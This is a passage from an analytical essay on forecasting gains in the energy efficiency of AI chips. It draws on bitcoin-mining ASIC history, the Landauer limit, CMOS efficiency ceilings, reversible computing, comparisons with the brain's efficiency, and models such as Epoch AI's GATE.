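For mining, the limit was between 24 and 82 billion hashes per joule. Chips made in the following years fell within this range. According to AnandTech's *Intel Has Two Generations of Bitcoin ASIC*, Intel's 7-nanometre chip computed 137 billion hashes per second on 2.5 watts, which is 55 billion per joule. Bitdeer reported almost the same efficiency for its 4-nanometre SEAL01 chip.

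By 2026, the best machines had passed the forecast's upper limit. The SEALMINER A4 Ultra Hydro computes 106 billion hashes per joule, 29 percent more than that limit, and ForkLog gives a nearly identical figure for its rival, the Antminer S23. The forecast was therefore too low, but not by much. One reason may be that transistors kept shrinking past 5 nanometres, and factories now make 3-nanometre chips. Miners also run their chips at very low voltages, which saves energy but requires more silicon for the same speed. The best machines are now about ten times as efficient as the Antminer S9 of a decade ago, which amounts to one doubling every three years.

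Fidelity's *How Bitdeer Is Transforming Bitcoin Mining Machines* (March 2025) reports that mining ASICs have kept mostly the same basic design since 2014, and that the largest gains in efficiency came from better manufacturing. This supports the main argument of *The Accelerator Wall*.

### Promised and delivered efficiency

Gains from design had almost stopped in this field, but Bitdeer hoped to revive them with a new circuit that would reuse electric charge four to six times before discharging it. The company expected the circuit to use 75 to 80 percent less energy, a four- to fivefold gain in efficiency. It advertised a chip that would need as little as 5 joules per trillion hashes and planned to release it in the second quarter of 2025.

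The chip was late. In January 2026, Bitdeer (2026) reported that one of two alternative designs had reached 6 to 7 joules in tests, but this was for the chip alone in its most energy-efficient mode. The complete A4 machine, which went on sale in April, needs 9.45 joules, about 3 percent less than the 9.7 its predecessor needed in trials. Blockspace's *Class action lawsuit targets Bitdeer over SEAL04 chip delays, seeks damages* describes a suit by investors who allege that the company misled them about the chip's efficiency and schedule.

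The first company to announce a mining ASIC had similar problems. Butterfly Labs took orders in June 2012 and planned to deliver in November. Taylor reports that the chip used four to eight times as much power as expected, so the company had to redesign all its machines and took nearly a year to clear the backlog. A forecaster who relies on a manufacturer's projection could therefore be wrong by a factor of two to eight, even for a task as simple as mining.

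### Google's first TPU, Anton and the CSET report

The closest precedent for AI is Google's first TPU. Google designed the chip to avoid doubling its data centres for speech recognition alone. According to Fuchs and Wentzlaff, it ran neural networks with 80 times the energy efficiency of CPUs. It combined several of the techniques that make specialised circuits more efficient, including 8-bit integers and a systolic array.

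This gain is much smaller than the 5,600-fold improvement in mining, partly because the TPU had to read its weights from separate memory chips, whereas a mining chip reads almost nothing. A designer who starts from a current AI chip can also no longer make this gain. *AI Accelerator Survey and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2021) found that 8-bit integers had become the usual format for inference accelerators by 2021. By then, NVIDIA's GPUs also had instructions that performed whole blocks of multiplications.

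Scientific simulation is harder to specialise for than mining. Anton, a series of machines from D. E. Shaw Research, simulates how the atoms in a molecule move. Each step of the simulation depends on the one before, so the machine can't calculate thousands of steps at once, the way a miner can test thousands of numbers. Its chips also have to exchange the atoms' positions at every step. Anton is designed to finish one long simulation quickly, so its advantage is mainly in latency. This speedup isn't comparable to a gain in hashes per joule, and a service with many users might not benefit equally.

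CSET's 2020 report used the example of an AI chip a thousand times as efficient as a CPU. That lies between the gains of 80 times for the TPU and 5,600 times for mining, so it is plausible for a task that suits specialised circuits well. Today's GPUs already provide most of this gain, as they do most of the TPU's. CSET's comparison of the gain to 26 years of progress applies only to CPUs, since NVIDIA's GPUs took about ten years to improve their peak speed a thousandfold.

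### Recent gains in AI chips

The V100, released in 2017, was NVIDIA's first GPU with circuits for matrix multiplication, so comparing it with later chips shows how much they improved after that first specialisation. The B200 of 2024 has 160 times the V100's peak speed but draws about 1,000 watts instead of 300, so at peak speed it does about 48 times as much computation per joule.

Much of this gain came from changing the calculation. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers contributes a factor of about four if speed doubles each time the length halves, and skipping zeros contributes another factor of two. The remaining factor of six comes from better transistors and all other improvements to the design. This factor amounts to one doubling every 2.7 years, close to the recent pace in mining.

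The latest step in this series, from the H100 to the B200, was similar. Peak speed rose fivefold and peak speed per watt rose 3.5-fold, but these figures include a change from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers. Without that change, speed per watt rose about 1.75-fold in two years.

Manufacturers' headline figures can be much higher. NVIDIA, for example, estimates that its new GPUs combined with Groq chips produce up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt. Such a figure also depends on the model, the batch size and the memory, so only the gain per watt at equal precision is a good measure of improvements in circuits and transistors.

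Power ratings can distort the comparison too. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, studied servers with eight H100s and a rating of 10.2 kilowatts. Even demanding training runs averaged no more than 76 percent of this, or about 970 watts per GPU, while the GPU itself is rated at 700 watts. Using the server's rating would therefore overestimate the energy by a factor of at least 1.3, and using only the GPUs' ratings could underestimate it by a factor of up to 1.4. A forecaster should use the same kind of measurement for both generations.

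### Applying the record to a new projection

The plausible gain depends mainly on whether the baseline chip already has circuits for the task. The 28-nanometre GPU had none for SHA-256, which left room for a 420-fold improvement, whereas current GPUs already have circuits for matrix multiplication. In the four fields that Fuchs and Wentzlaff studied, once specialised hardware existed, better design improved it by a factor of one to six, and most further progress came from better transistors. In AI chips, shorter numbers and faster memory also contributed.

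If models still rely on matrix multiplication, a thousandfold gain over current AI chips would therefore require a factor of at least 170 from something other than the design improvements seen in these fields. Using shorter numbers can't provide much of that factor, since the B200 already uses four bits. For an algorithm that GPUs run badly, specialised hardware could again bring a large initial gain, but of these cases only mining, which needs very little memory, shows a gain in the hundreds over a GPU.

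A chip that ran a large language model with ten times the energy efficiency of a GPU made on the same process would count against this view, provided that its answers were equally accurate, both chips ran full batches, and the comparison included the power of the complete systems. So would a series of large design gains in a mature field. For example, if Bitdeer's charge-reusing circuit reached 5 joules per trillion hashes without newer transistors, it would show that large gains were still possible even for SHA-256, after ten years of nearly unchanged designs.

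These past cases are also weaker evidence about analogue and probabilistic chips, because they all involve ordinary digital circuits. Replacing the basic device could bring another initial gain, as the move from CPUs to ASICs did.

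## Testing a projection against physical limits and the human brain

Physics can sometimes rule out a projected gain even though past cases can't, because certain steps of a calculation need a minimum amount of energy however engineers arrange the circuits. The human brain is another point of comparison, since it achieves general intelligence on about 20 watts.

### The least energy for erasing a bit

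In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must release heat whenever it erases information. Before the erasure, a bit can be 0 or 1. Afterwards it is 0 in either case, so the chip has half as many possible states as before. By the second law of thermodynamics, the number of possible states of the chip and its surroundings together cannot fall. The surroundings therefore have to gain states, which they do by absorbing heat. The minimum is called the Landauer limit:

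energy per erased bit = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin), *T* is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At room temperature (300 kelvins), the limit is 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules.

Single experimental devices can get close to this limit. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory cell that flips a bit using an estimated five times the minimum energy, with a claimed millionfold advantage over today's chips. But the cell works at −269°C, so a refrigerator has to remove its heat. Even a perfect refrigerator would need about 70 joules to remove each joule of heat, which would cut a millionfold advantage to about 14,000-fold. Real refrigerators need several times more energy than a perfect one.

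### From one bit to one multiplication

An H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules per 16-bit operation, about 240 million times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit. Much of this difference would remain in any ordinary chip.

One reason is that a multiplication takes many steps. A simple multiplier for 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch in a typical operation. A 16-bit multiplier needs about 16 times as many.

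The switches also have to be reliable. Thermal motion can push a transistor into the wrong state, and in the simplest model the chance of this is e<sup>−*E*/*kT*</sup>, where *E* is the energy that separates the two states. At the Landauer limit the chance is one half, so the switch is useless. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a maximum clock speed of 1.83 billion ticks per second. If a tenth of the transistors switch at each tick, the chip has about 1.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> switching events per second.

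| Energy per switch | Joules | Errors in a chip like the H100 |
|---|---|---|
| *kT* ln 2 | 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> | Half of all switches |
| 20 *kT* | 8 × 10<sup>−20</sup> | 30 billion per second |
| 40 *kT* | 1.7 × 10<sup>−19</sup> | 60 per second |
| 60 *kT* | 2.5 × 10<sup>−19</sup> | One every three months |

A chip that made only one error every three months would therefore need almost 90 times the Landauer limit in energy for each switch. Finally, each transistor has to charge the wire that carries its output to the next one, and an ordinary chip turns that energy into heat too.

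### The ceiling for ordinary chips

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, combine these costs into an estimate of the best efficiency that CMOS, the transistor technology of nearly all digital chips, could ever reach. They add the energy of the switches to the energy of the wires:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

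Capacitance measures how much charge a wire stores per volt. Each switch charges at least one wire, so the model uses the same range for the number of wires as for the number of switches. All the figures are for 4-bit operations.

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10<sup>−20</sup> to 10<sup>−18</sup> joules | Landauer limit plus a margin for reliability |
| Switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | A bare multiplier, up to one with much control logic |
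| Capacitance per metre | 2 × 10<sup>−11</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>−10</sup> farads | A tenth of today's value, up to today's value |
| Wire length per switch | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | Five times the spacing of future transistors |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | Laboratory results and an industry roadmap |

The paper gives the Landauer limit as 4 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, which is *kT* without the factor of ln 2, but the omission hardly matters given such wide ranges.

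At the logarithmic midpoint of each range, 300 switches use 5.2 × 10<sup>−17</sup> joules and the wires use 5.5 × 10<sup>−17</sup>, which allows about 9 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per joule. Ho and colleagues leave out leakage, the small current that flows through transistors when they are off. They estimate that, with the best future transistors, a chip the size of the H100 would lose at most 24 millionths of a watt to leakage at 0.1 volts.

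They then drew random values from all the ranges and calculated the result each time. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per joule. This is lower than the figure from the middle values because high energy use by either the switches or the wires dominates the total.

The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> 16-bit operations per joule. To compare this with their limit for 4-bit operations, Ho and colleagues assume that energy use grows with the square of the number's length, so a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The limit for 16-bit operations is then 2.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> per joule, 207 times the H100's figure. Their summary of the paper gives the remaining possible gain in efficiency as 50 to 1,000 times. This range covers roughly one standard deviation either side of the central estimate, so the model implies about a one-in-six chance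 that the possible gain exceeds 1,000 times. If every quantity took its most favourable value at once, the gain would be about 45,000 times.

Redesign could provide only part of the 207-fold gain. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 has about ten times as many transistors per 16-bit operation as a bare multiplier needs, and a more specialised circuit could remove some of this overhead. The rest would have to come from smaller transistors, shorter wires and lower voltages. The ceiling covers mainly the arithmetic units and their short internal wires, so a chip that reads every weight from main memory to generate text for one user would stay far below it.

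### How much room newer chips have used

The B200 does about 1.75 times as many operations per joule as the H100 at equal precision. By that measure, newer chips have reduced the remaining room for improvement from 207-fold to about 118-fold.

At 4 bits, the B200 does about 10,000 trillion operations per second on 1,000 watts without skipping zeros, or 10<sup>13</sup> per joule. The ceiling of 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> per joule is 470 times higher. This gap is larger than the one at 16 bits because ideal multipliers would use 16 times less energy at 4 bits than at 16, whereas real chips have gained only about a factor of four. The 470-fold figure is probably too optimistic, because shorter numbers save less energy in additions than in multiplications.

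John Hennessy, a computer architect at Stanford University, points out that peak speed has grown faster than speed per watt. In his slides *Hurdles on the road to AGI* (Hennessy, 2026), he concludes that specialised chips have already delivered most of the easy gains.

### Disputes over wires and voltage

Some of the evidence that Ho and colleagues cite suggests a lower ceiling. The capacitance of wires on chips stayed about the same between 2007 and 2022. The industry roadmap they use forecasts that by 2037 it will not improve, transistors will shrink only slightly, and voltage will fall only to 0.6 volts. If these forecasts describe the final limit, and each operation charges 300 wires, energy efficiency could rise to only about 11 times that of the H100.

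Voltage has a large effect because wire energy grows with its square. In theory, a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts. Ho and colleagues reject this figure because at that voltage a transistor would pass only about four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the energy savings. Other researchers they cite think practical chips need at least 0.5 volts. Using 0.5 volts would roughly quadruple the wire energy in the calculation with middle values.

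In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (Byrnes, 2023), the physicist Steven Byrnes argues that wires could lose much less energy. The essay predates the paper by Ho and colleagues but challenges one of its assumptions, that switches and wires use the same voltage. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal of about 0.7 millivolts is enough to stand out from the noise in a wire. Energy loss scales with the square of the voltage, so a wire at the lower voltage would lose about 500,000 times less energy.

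Chips would then need a tiny voltage converter at every transistor, or a new kind of switch that works at very low voltages, such as a mechanical contact. Byrnes thinks several of these ideas are physically sound, but he isn't counting on any of them reaching commercial chips. Even if one did and eliminated all wire losses, the switches would still need energy. The middle estimate for the switches alone is 1.9 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per joule, which raises the possible gain over the H100 from 207-fold to about 850-fold.

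### Computing without erasing

Ho and colleagues leave out reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits. The Landauer limit applies only to erasure, so a reversible computer could in principle use less energy per step than the limit.

An ordinary AND gate loses information. Its output is 0 for three of the four possible inputs, so nobody can tell from a 0 which inputs produced it. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover them. For example, a gate with three bits can leave the first two unchanged and flip the third only if both are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. After the result has been used, applying the gate again returns the third bit to 0 without erasing information.

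The chip also has to recover the energy in its wires. An ordinary chip connects each wire abruptly to the power supply or to ground, and the energy becomes heat. If the voltage rises and falls gradually, a circuit called a resonator can recover most of the energy for the next clock cycle, and slower changes produce less heat.

Hannah Earley, who co-founded the reversible-computing company Vaire, told the science site FirstPrinciples that running a chip at half speed cuts its energy use to a quarter. She must mean energy per second. The chip also does half as much work in that time, so the energy per operation falls by half. Quanta Magazine (2025) explains that AI is suited to slower chips because many of them can share the work of a few fast ones. Slow chips may also need less cooling, so engineers could pack them more closely.

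By this rule, however, a thousandfold energy saving requires a thousand times as many chips. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and its electricity for five years at about $3,000. If the H100 were reversible, replacing one running at full speed with two running at half speed would save $1,500 in electricity but add $30,000 in chip purchases. The trade would look better if the chips were valued at their manufacturing cost, which is much lower than their price.

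Reversible circuits also need more gates, space to keep intermediate results and extra steps to undo them. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about AI hardware, lists these drawbacks in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023). He adds that ordinary chips erase small errors at every step, while in a reversible chip the errors build up until the computer corrects them, which uses energy. The physicist David Wolpert is more dismissive, saying in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) that most of today's statistical physicists ignore logically reversible computation because they consider it a non-starter.

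Vaire has since built working circuits. Kahn (2025), in *Startup working on 'reversible computing' chip for AI*, reports that the company found a 50 percent energy saving in its first tests. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that Ice River, a chip the company tested in August 2025, used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip for the same computation.

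Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for the chip's adder and 1.77 for a simpler array of capacitors. If the factor is energy use without recovery divided by energy use with it, 1.41 means a 29 percent saving, which matches the Science News figure. The chip uses an old 22-nanometre process and handles data at 500 million cycles per second, less than a third of the H100's clock speed.

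Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* describes Vaire's early chips as proofs of concept, not products. In September 2026, t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* called the company's latest component promising but said that more demonstrations were needed. A forecaster can therefore use a measured factor of about 1.4 for an adder, but has no measured figure yet for a complete AI chip.

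### How efficient is the brain?

Moravec compared computers with the brain by counting possible states. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) instead estimates how many FLOP/s a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. The main method is to estimate the computation needed to model the brain's signals in enough detail to match its performance. Carlsmith finds 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s plausible, and thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> is enough.

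Dividing these figures by 20 watts gives FLOP per joule. The table compares the results with the H100's 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> 16-bit operations per joule and the B200's 10<sup>13</sup> 4-bit operations per joule. A ratio below 1 means the chip is more efficient than the brain.

| FLOP/s to match the brain | FLOP per joule at 20 watts | Brain relative to H100 | Brain relative to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
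| 10<sup>13</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 35 | 5 |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 3,500 | 500 |

The brain could therefore be anywhere from less efficient than current chips to thousands of times more efficient. The B200 column applies only if 4-bit operations are precise enough to do the brain's work.

Carlsmith's figures are based on the assumption of adequate memory and bandwidth, but real chips often lack both. Cannell (2022) estimates in *Brain Efficiency* that a 2021 GPU could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network but had less than a thousandth of the memory required. Fetching all the connection strengths from memory chips a hundred times a second would take about 300 kilowatts, 15,000 times the brain's power. The brain avoids this fetching because each connection stores its own strength.

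Hennessy says that a data centre uses 1,000 to 10,000 times as much power as the brain. This ratio compares total power, regardless of how much work each does, so it is compatible with the lower ratio in the middle row of the table. At 1,000 times the brain's power, a data centre would draw 20 kilowatts, enough for about 29 H100s. They could do 2.9 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, the work of 29 brains at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s each. For the same work, the data centre would therefore use 1,000 / 29, or about 35, times as much power as a brain, as in the table. Hennessy's ratio would measure the difference in efficiency only if the whole data centre did the work of a single brain.

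### Is the brain close to the limit?

Cannell argues that the brain is already near the practical limit of efficiency, so hardware that matched it would have little room left to improve. If the brain were instead a million times less efficient than possible, AI hardware could match it and still improve by six orders of magnitude.

He starts with wires, which fill most of the volume of both brains and chips. He treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumes that a bit uses at least one unit of switching energy in each tile. If that unit is large enough for reliable signals, sending a bit one millimetre takes about 100 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule). At a tenth of a volt and with complex error correction, it takes about 10 femtojoules. Real chips use similar amounts. By the same rule, the brain's wiring needs between 0.1 and 1 watt.

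Cannell then considers the synapses, the connections between neurons, and treats each one as an analogue multiplier with up to 8 bits of precision. The number of electric charges in a signal varies at random, so a precise signal needs many of them, about 100,000 for 8 bits. He estimates that this takes another 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain. He puts the brain's actual power at about 10 watts and concludes that the brain is within roughly a factor of ten of the limit for its size. He estimates that GPUs are a factor of 10 to 100 from their limit, which is close to the lower part of the range that Ho and colleagues later gave.

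In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil disputes Cannell's physics (DaemonicSigil, 2023). DaemonicSigil argues that a reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a computer can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, and multiplication doesn't have to be analogue. DaemonicSigil calculates that a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers needs no more than 0.32 electronvolts, or 5 × 10<sup>−20</sup> joules, because it only has to erase the 16 input bits. DaemonicSigil interprets Cannell's analogue method as needing about 6,000 electronvolts, almost 19,000 times as much.

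Cannell replied that his limits apply only to conventional computers, which dissipate the energy of every bit, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. This is a large concession about what any future technology could do, but it matters less for a forecast about the next few generations of chips.

A prize contest for checking Cannell's claims also cast doubt on the rule for wires. One entrant calculated that a commercial coaxial cable loses about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, 200 times less than Cannell's lower figure. The example shows that the rule is not a law of physics, but the cable is far too thick to use on a chip, so it remains open whether tiny wires could do as well. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a self-described layman who judged the contest, had been sympathetic to Cannell's view. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (Gietelink Oldenziel,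 2023), he wrote that he had become "much more skeptical" and that the tile model was probably invalid.

Yudkowsky raised another objection, about the brain itself, in the comments on Gietelink Oldenziel's announcement of the prize. A synapse releases about 10,000 molecules to pass on one signal, and thousands of ions cross the cell membrane as the signal travels. Cells then use energy to pump them all back. He could not see how such a system could be within even a factor of 1,000 of the limit. Cannell answered that a synapse also has to store and update a connection strength, and that the many particles provide the necessary precision. Yudkowsky was not convinced that this explained a 10,000-fold redundancy. The physicist Jess Riedel also thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*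 (2020).

Cannell's conclusion about chips is more convincing than his argument about the brain, because Ho and colleagues reached a similar figure without his tile model. If the brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, their ceiling for 16-bit operations is about six times the brain's efficiency. If it performs 10<sup>17</sup>, the brain would be 17 times more efficient than that ceiling, so ordinary chips could never match it at 16 bits. The brain's efficiency is too uncertain to confirm or refute the ceiling.

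### What a millionfold gain would require

If the B200 became a million times as efficient, each 4-bit operation would take 10<sup>−19</sup> joules, enough to erase 35 bits at the Landauer limit. A 4-bit multiplier alone switches about 30 transistors. An ordinary chip could reach that efficiency only with no wire losses, almost no control logic, and switches that worked at an energy so low that thermal motion makes half of them wrong. A projection of another millionfold gain in energy efficiency therefore has to assume something other than ordinary digital circuits.

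Reversible computing is the clearest candidate. An H100 uses about 14 million times as much energy for an 8-bit multiply-add as DaemonicSigil's minimum for the multiplication, so the laws of physics allow a large enough gain. But even if ordinary chips first achieved the full 207-fold gain, reversible circuits would have to add a factor of almost 5,000. By Earley's rule, the same throughput would then take about 5,000 times as many chips, so the chips would also have to become thousands of times cheaper.

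The brain is evidence for a further millionfold gain in efficiency only if matching the brain takes far more computation than Carlsmith expects. To be a million times as efficient as an H100, the brain, which uses 20 watts, would have to do the equivalent of about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. That is nearly 300 times the top of the range Carlsmith finds plausible. Carlsmith doesn't rule out a requirement this high, but gives less than a 10 percent chance that it exceeds 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s.

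Analogue or probabilistic hardware might also achieve the projected gain, but it would need a suitable new algorithm. A forecaster should estimate the chance of finding that algorithm separately from the efficiency of the device.

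## Turning a possible gain into a dated forecast

A forecaster who has estimated the gains from circuits, memory and new devices still has to combine them into one number and predict when chips with that gain will be in use. Multiplying all the estimates together usually gives a figure that is far too high.

### Which factors multiply

The energy a language model needs for an answer is a product:

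energy per answer = operations per answer × energy per operation

If pruning halves the number of operations and better circuits halve the energy of each one, the energy per answer falls to a quarter. Gains multiply like this when each one changes a different term of a product.

The energy per operation is the sum of what arithmetic, memory, links between chips and cooling use, so efficiency gains in separate parts don't multiply. Making both arithmetic and memory ten times as efficient cuts the energy used by those two parts tenfold, not a hundredfold, and leaves the rest unchanged. Factors that remove the same waste, such as the instruction overhead that both FPGAs and specialised chips avoid, count only once.

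All the factors need the same baseline, preferably the best chip on sale, running well-tuned software in full batches. The energy per operation can't fall below the physical limit, which for ordinary digital chips limits the gain to about 470-fold over the B200 at 4 bits.

The last correction is for idle hardware. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that 128 Jalapeño chips, OpenAI's first for inference, can together read more than a million billion bytes per second, enough in theory for 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second for each user. OpenAI acknowledged that the real system runs well below this rate because its circuits often wait for data still in transit. OpenAI also argued against building separate chips for each stage of inference, because some of them would sit idle but still draw power when the mix of work changes.

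### A worked example

All the inputs in this example are illustrative. A careless forecaster collects four figures for the gain in energy efficiency.

| Source of gain | Factor | Baseline behind the factor |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised circuits | 100 | A CPU |
| Shorter numbers | 16 | A chip that uses 32-bit numbers |
| Memory beside the arithmetic units | 20 | A GPU serving one user |
| Skipping zeros | 4 | A chip that can't skip any |

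The product is 128,000. Skipping zeros reduces the number of operations rather than the energy each one uses. Without it, the product is 32,000, which is still almost 70 times the physical limit.

A more careful forecaster starts from a current GPU that uses 4-bit numbers and runs full batches, and assumes that arithmetic takes 40 percent of the energy, memory another 40 percent, and links, cooling and power supply the remaining 20. The baseline already includes most of the savings in arithmetic, which leaves a factor of 1.1 from circuits, 1.3 from shorter numbers and 2 from skipping zeros, or about 2.9 in total. Moving the memory closer saves a factor of 5 instead of 20, because the users in a batch already share each read of the weights. The table includes a much more generous set of assumptions.

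| Part of the energy | Today | Cautious factor | Energy left | Generous factor | Energy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 40 | 2.9 | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Memory | 40 | 5 | 8 | 20 | 2 |
| Links, cooling, power supply | 20 | 1 | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | | 42 | | 16 |
| Gain | | | 2.4 | | 6.3 |

Suppose also that the GPU is busy 60 percent of the time and the new chip only 40 percent, because it suits fewer kinds of work. If an idle chip draws half its full power, each unit of useful work takes 1.33 times the ideal energy on the GPU and 1.75 times on the new chip. The gain falls to 1.8 in the cautious case and 4.8 in the generous one.

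Multiplying the upper ends of several ranges is another common mistake. Suppose three independent factors each have a 10 percent chance of exceeding their upper estimates. If the factors are about equally uncertain and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their product has only about a 1 percent chance of exceeding the product of those estimates.

### One chip, two very different gains

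Measured results can mislead in the same way as projections. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares the company's chip with NVIDIA's GB300 on the language model DeepSeek R1. With each system at its highest throughput, Jalapeño processed 1.7 times as many tokens per second per kilowatt. At 169 tokens per second per user, the fastest the GB300 could reach, Jalapeño processed 104 times as many. The GB300 runs very inefficiently at that speed, so the larger figure is relevant only to a buyer who needs such fast answers.

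The smaller figure also depends on the baseline. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) argue that the fair comparison is with NVIDIA's newer Rubin chips, which use the same generation of memory. They estimate that Jalapeño produces more tokens per megawatt than Rubin but about the same number per dollar. Jalapeño may still improve, because Rubin used speculative decoding in this comparison and Jalapeño did not. However, OpenAI supplied the figures. The analysts watched some of the tests, but the tests covered only single requests, not the long exchanges typical of AI agents.

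### Forethought's two and six orders of magnitude

The research organisation Forethought describes its essay *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) as a rough note. The essay estimates how far AI could improve if physics were the only limit. It puts the possible gain at about two orders of magnitude for chips of the present kind, based on the 200-fold estimate by Ho and colleagues, and at about six in total if chips approach the Landauer limit.

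The figure of six comes from the Landauer limit, at which a joule can erase 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and puts out 8, so it must erase at least 8, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. That gives 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per joule. Current chips perform about 10<sup>13</sup>, so the remaining gain is about three-millionfold, or 6.5 orders of magnitude, though reversible computing could go further.

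This is a limit for an ideal machine. If an ordinary 8-bit multiplier switches about 120 transistors, and each needs 60 *kT* to be reliable, the switches alone allow only about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per joule, a thousandth of Forethought's limit. Wires would lower that further. The two orders of magnitude are therefore a better guide to ordinary chips, and the other four depend on a different way of computing.

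Forethought then adds 12 orders of magnitude for software and 5 for making more chips with energy available on Earth. Adding orders of magnitude multiplies the factors, which is correct here because each factor changes a different quantity: useful results per operation, operations per joule, and joules per year. But the total of 23 has no date, and Forethought warns that progress could slow long before it reaches these limits.

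### What GATE's hardware limit contains

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of how AI could automate work, measures hardware efficiency by the number of operations a dollar of hardware can do in a year. By default, this number starts at 10<sup>18</sup> and cannot exceed 10<sup>23</sup>, which looks like room for a 100,000-fold improvement in chips.

The two figures measure different costs. Epoch AI calculates the starting figure by dividing the operations an H100 could do in a year, about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup>, by a price of $40,000, which leaves out electricity. The maximum counts only electricity. It uses the physical limit of 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> 4-bit operations per joule and assumes the price of electricity falls from $0.10 to $0.01 per kilowatt-hour, so that a dollar buys about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Dividing by ten years of use gives 10<sup>23</sup> operations per dollar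 per year.

The next table breaks the increase into steps, using the H100's 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> 16-bit operations per joule.

| Step | Factor |
|---|---|
| Count electricity instead of the chip's price | 50 |
| Spread the result over ten years | 0.1 |
| Electricity at a tenth of the price | 10 |
| 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | 16 |
| More efficient chips at equal precision | 220 |
| Product | 176,000 |

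Epoch AI rounds the product down to 100,000. More efficient chips contribute a factor of only 220. Cheaper electricity contributes a factor of ten, but the ten-year period cancels it.

The maximum also requires chips to be almost free. A 700-watt chip at the physical limit would do 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations a year. To match GATE's maximum, the chip and ten years of electricity could cost no more than $1,100 in total. Electricity would cost about $610 even at the low price, leaving less than $500 for the chip. If the chip cost $40,000, like the H100, the maximum would be about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup>. Epoch AI acknowledges that other bottlenecks could matter first and lets users set the maximum up to a hundred times higher or lower.

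For a forecast of the next decade, this uncertainty hardly matters. In GATE, hardware efficiency grows by 27.5 percent a year at first and more slowly as it approaches the maximum:

growth rate = 27.5% × (log maximum − log current level) / (log maximum − log starting level)

The full model also adjusts the rate for research spending and for the growing difficulty of finding improvements. If these two effects cancel, the formula gives the following gains.

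| Years from the start | Maximum 10<sup>21</sup> | Maximum 10<sup>23</sup> | Maximum 10<sup>25</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| 20 | 44 | 79 | 106 |
| 40 | 245 | 1,190 | 2,900 |

Multiplying the assumed physical limit by 10,000 raises the ten-year gain by only about 30 percent. Doubling the initial growth rate would raise that gain from 12-fold to 79-fold. Anyone forecasting a date within the next ten years should therefore put more effort into estimating the pace of improvement than the physical limit.

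### A forecast that anyone can check

In an online discussion in late 2021, one participant gave a 65 percent chance that GPUs and similar chips would do ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10 percent chance of a hundredfold gain. This forecast has a date, a unit and probabilities, but doesn't specify the numerical precision of the operations.

The A100, the leading GPU at the time, did about 0.8 trillion 16-bit operations per joule. The B200 does 10 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, so by that count the tenfold gain arrived in 2024. At 16 bits, the B200 is only about three times as efficient as the A100, so programs that use 16-bit arithmetic have not had a tenfold gain. The 4-bit count is probably the fairer test, because the participant expected most of the gain to come from low-precision arithmetic.

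### From an idea to a building full of chips

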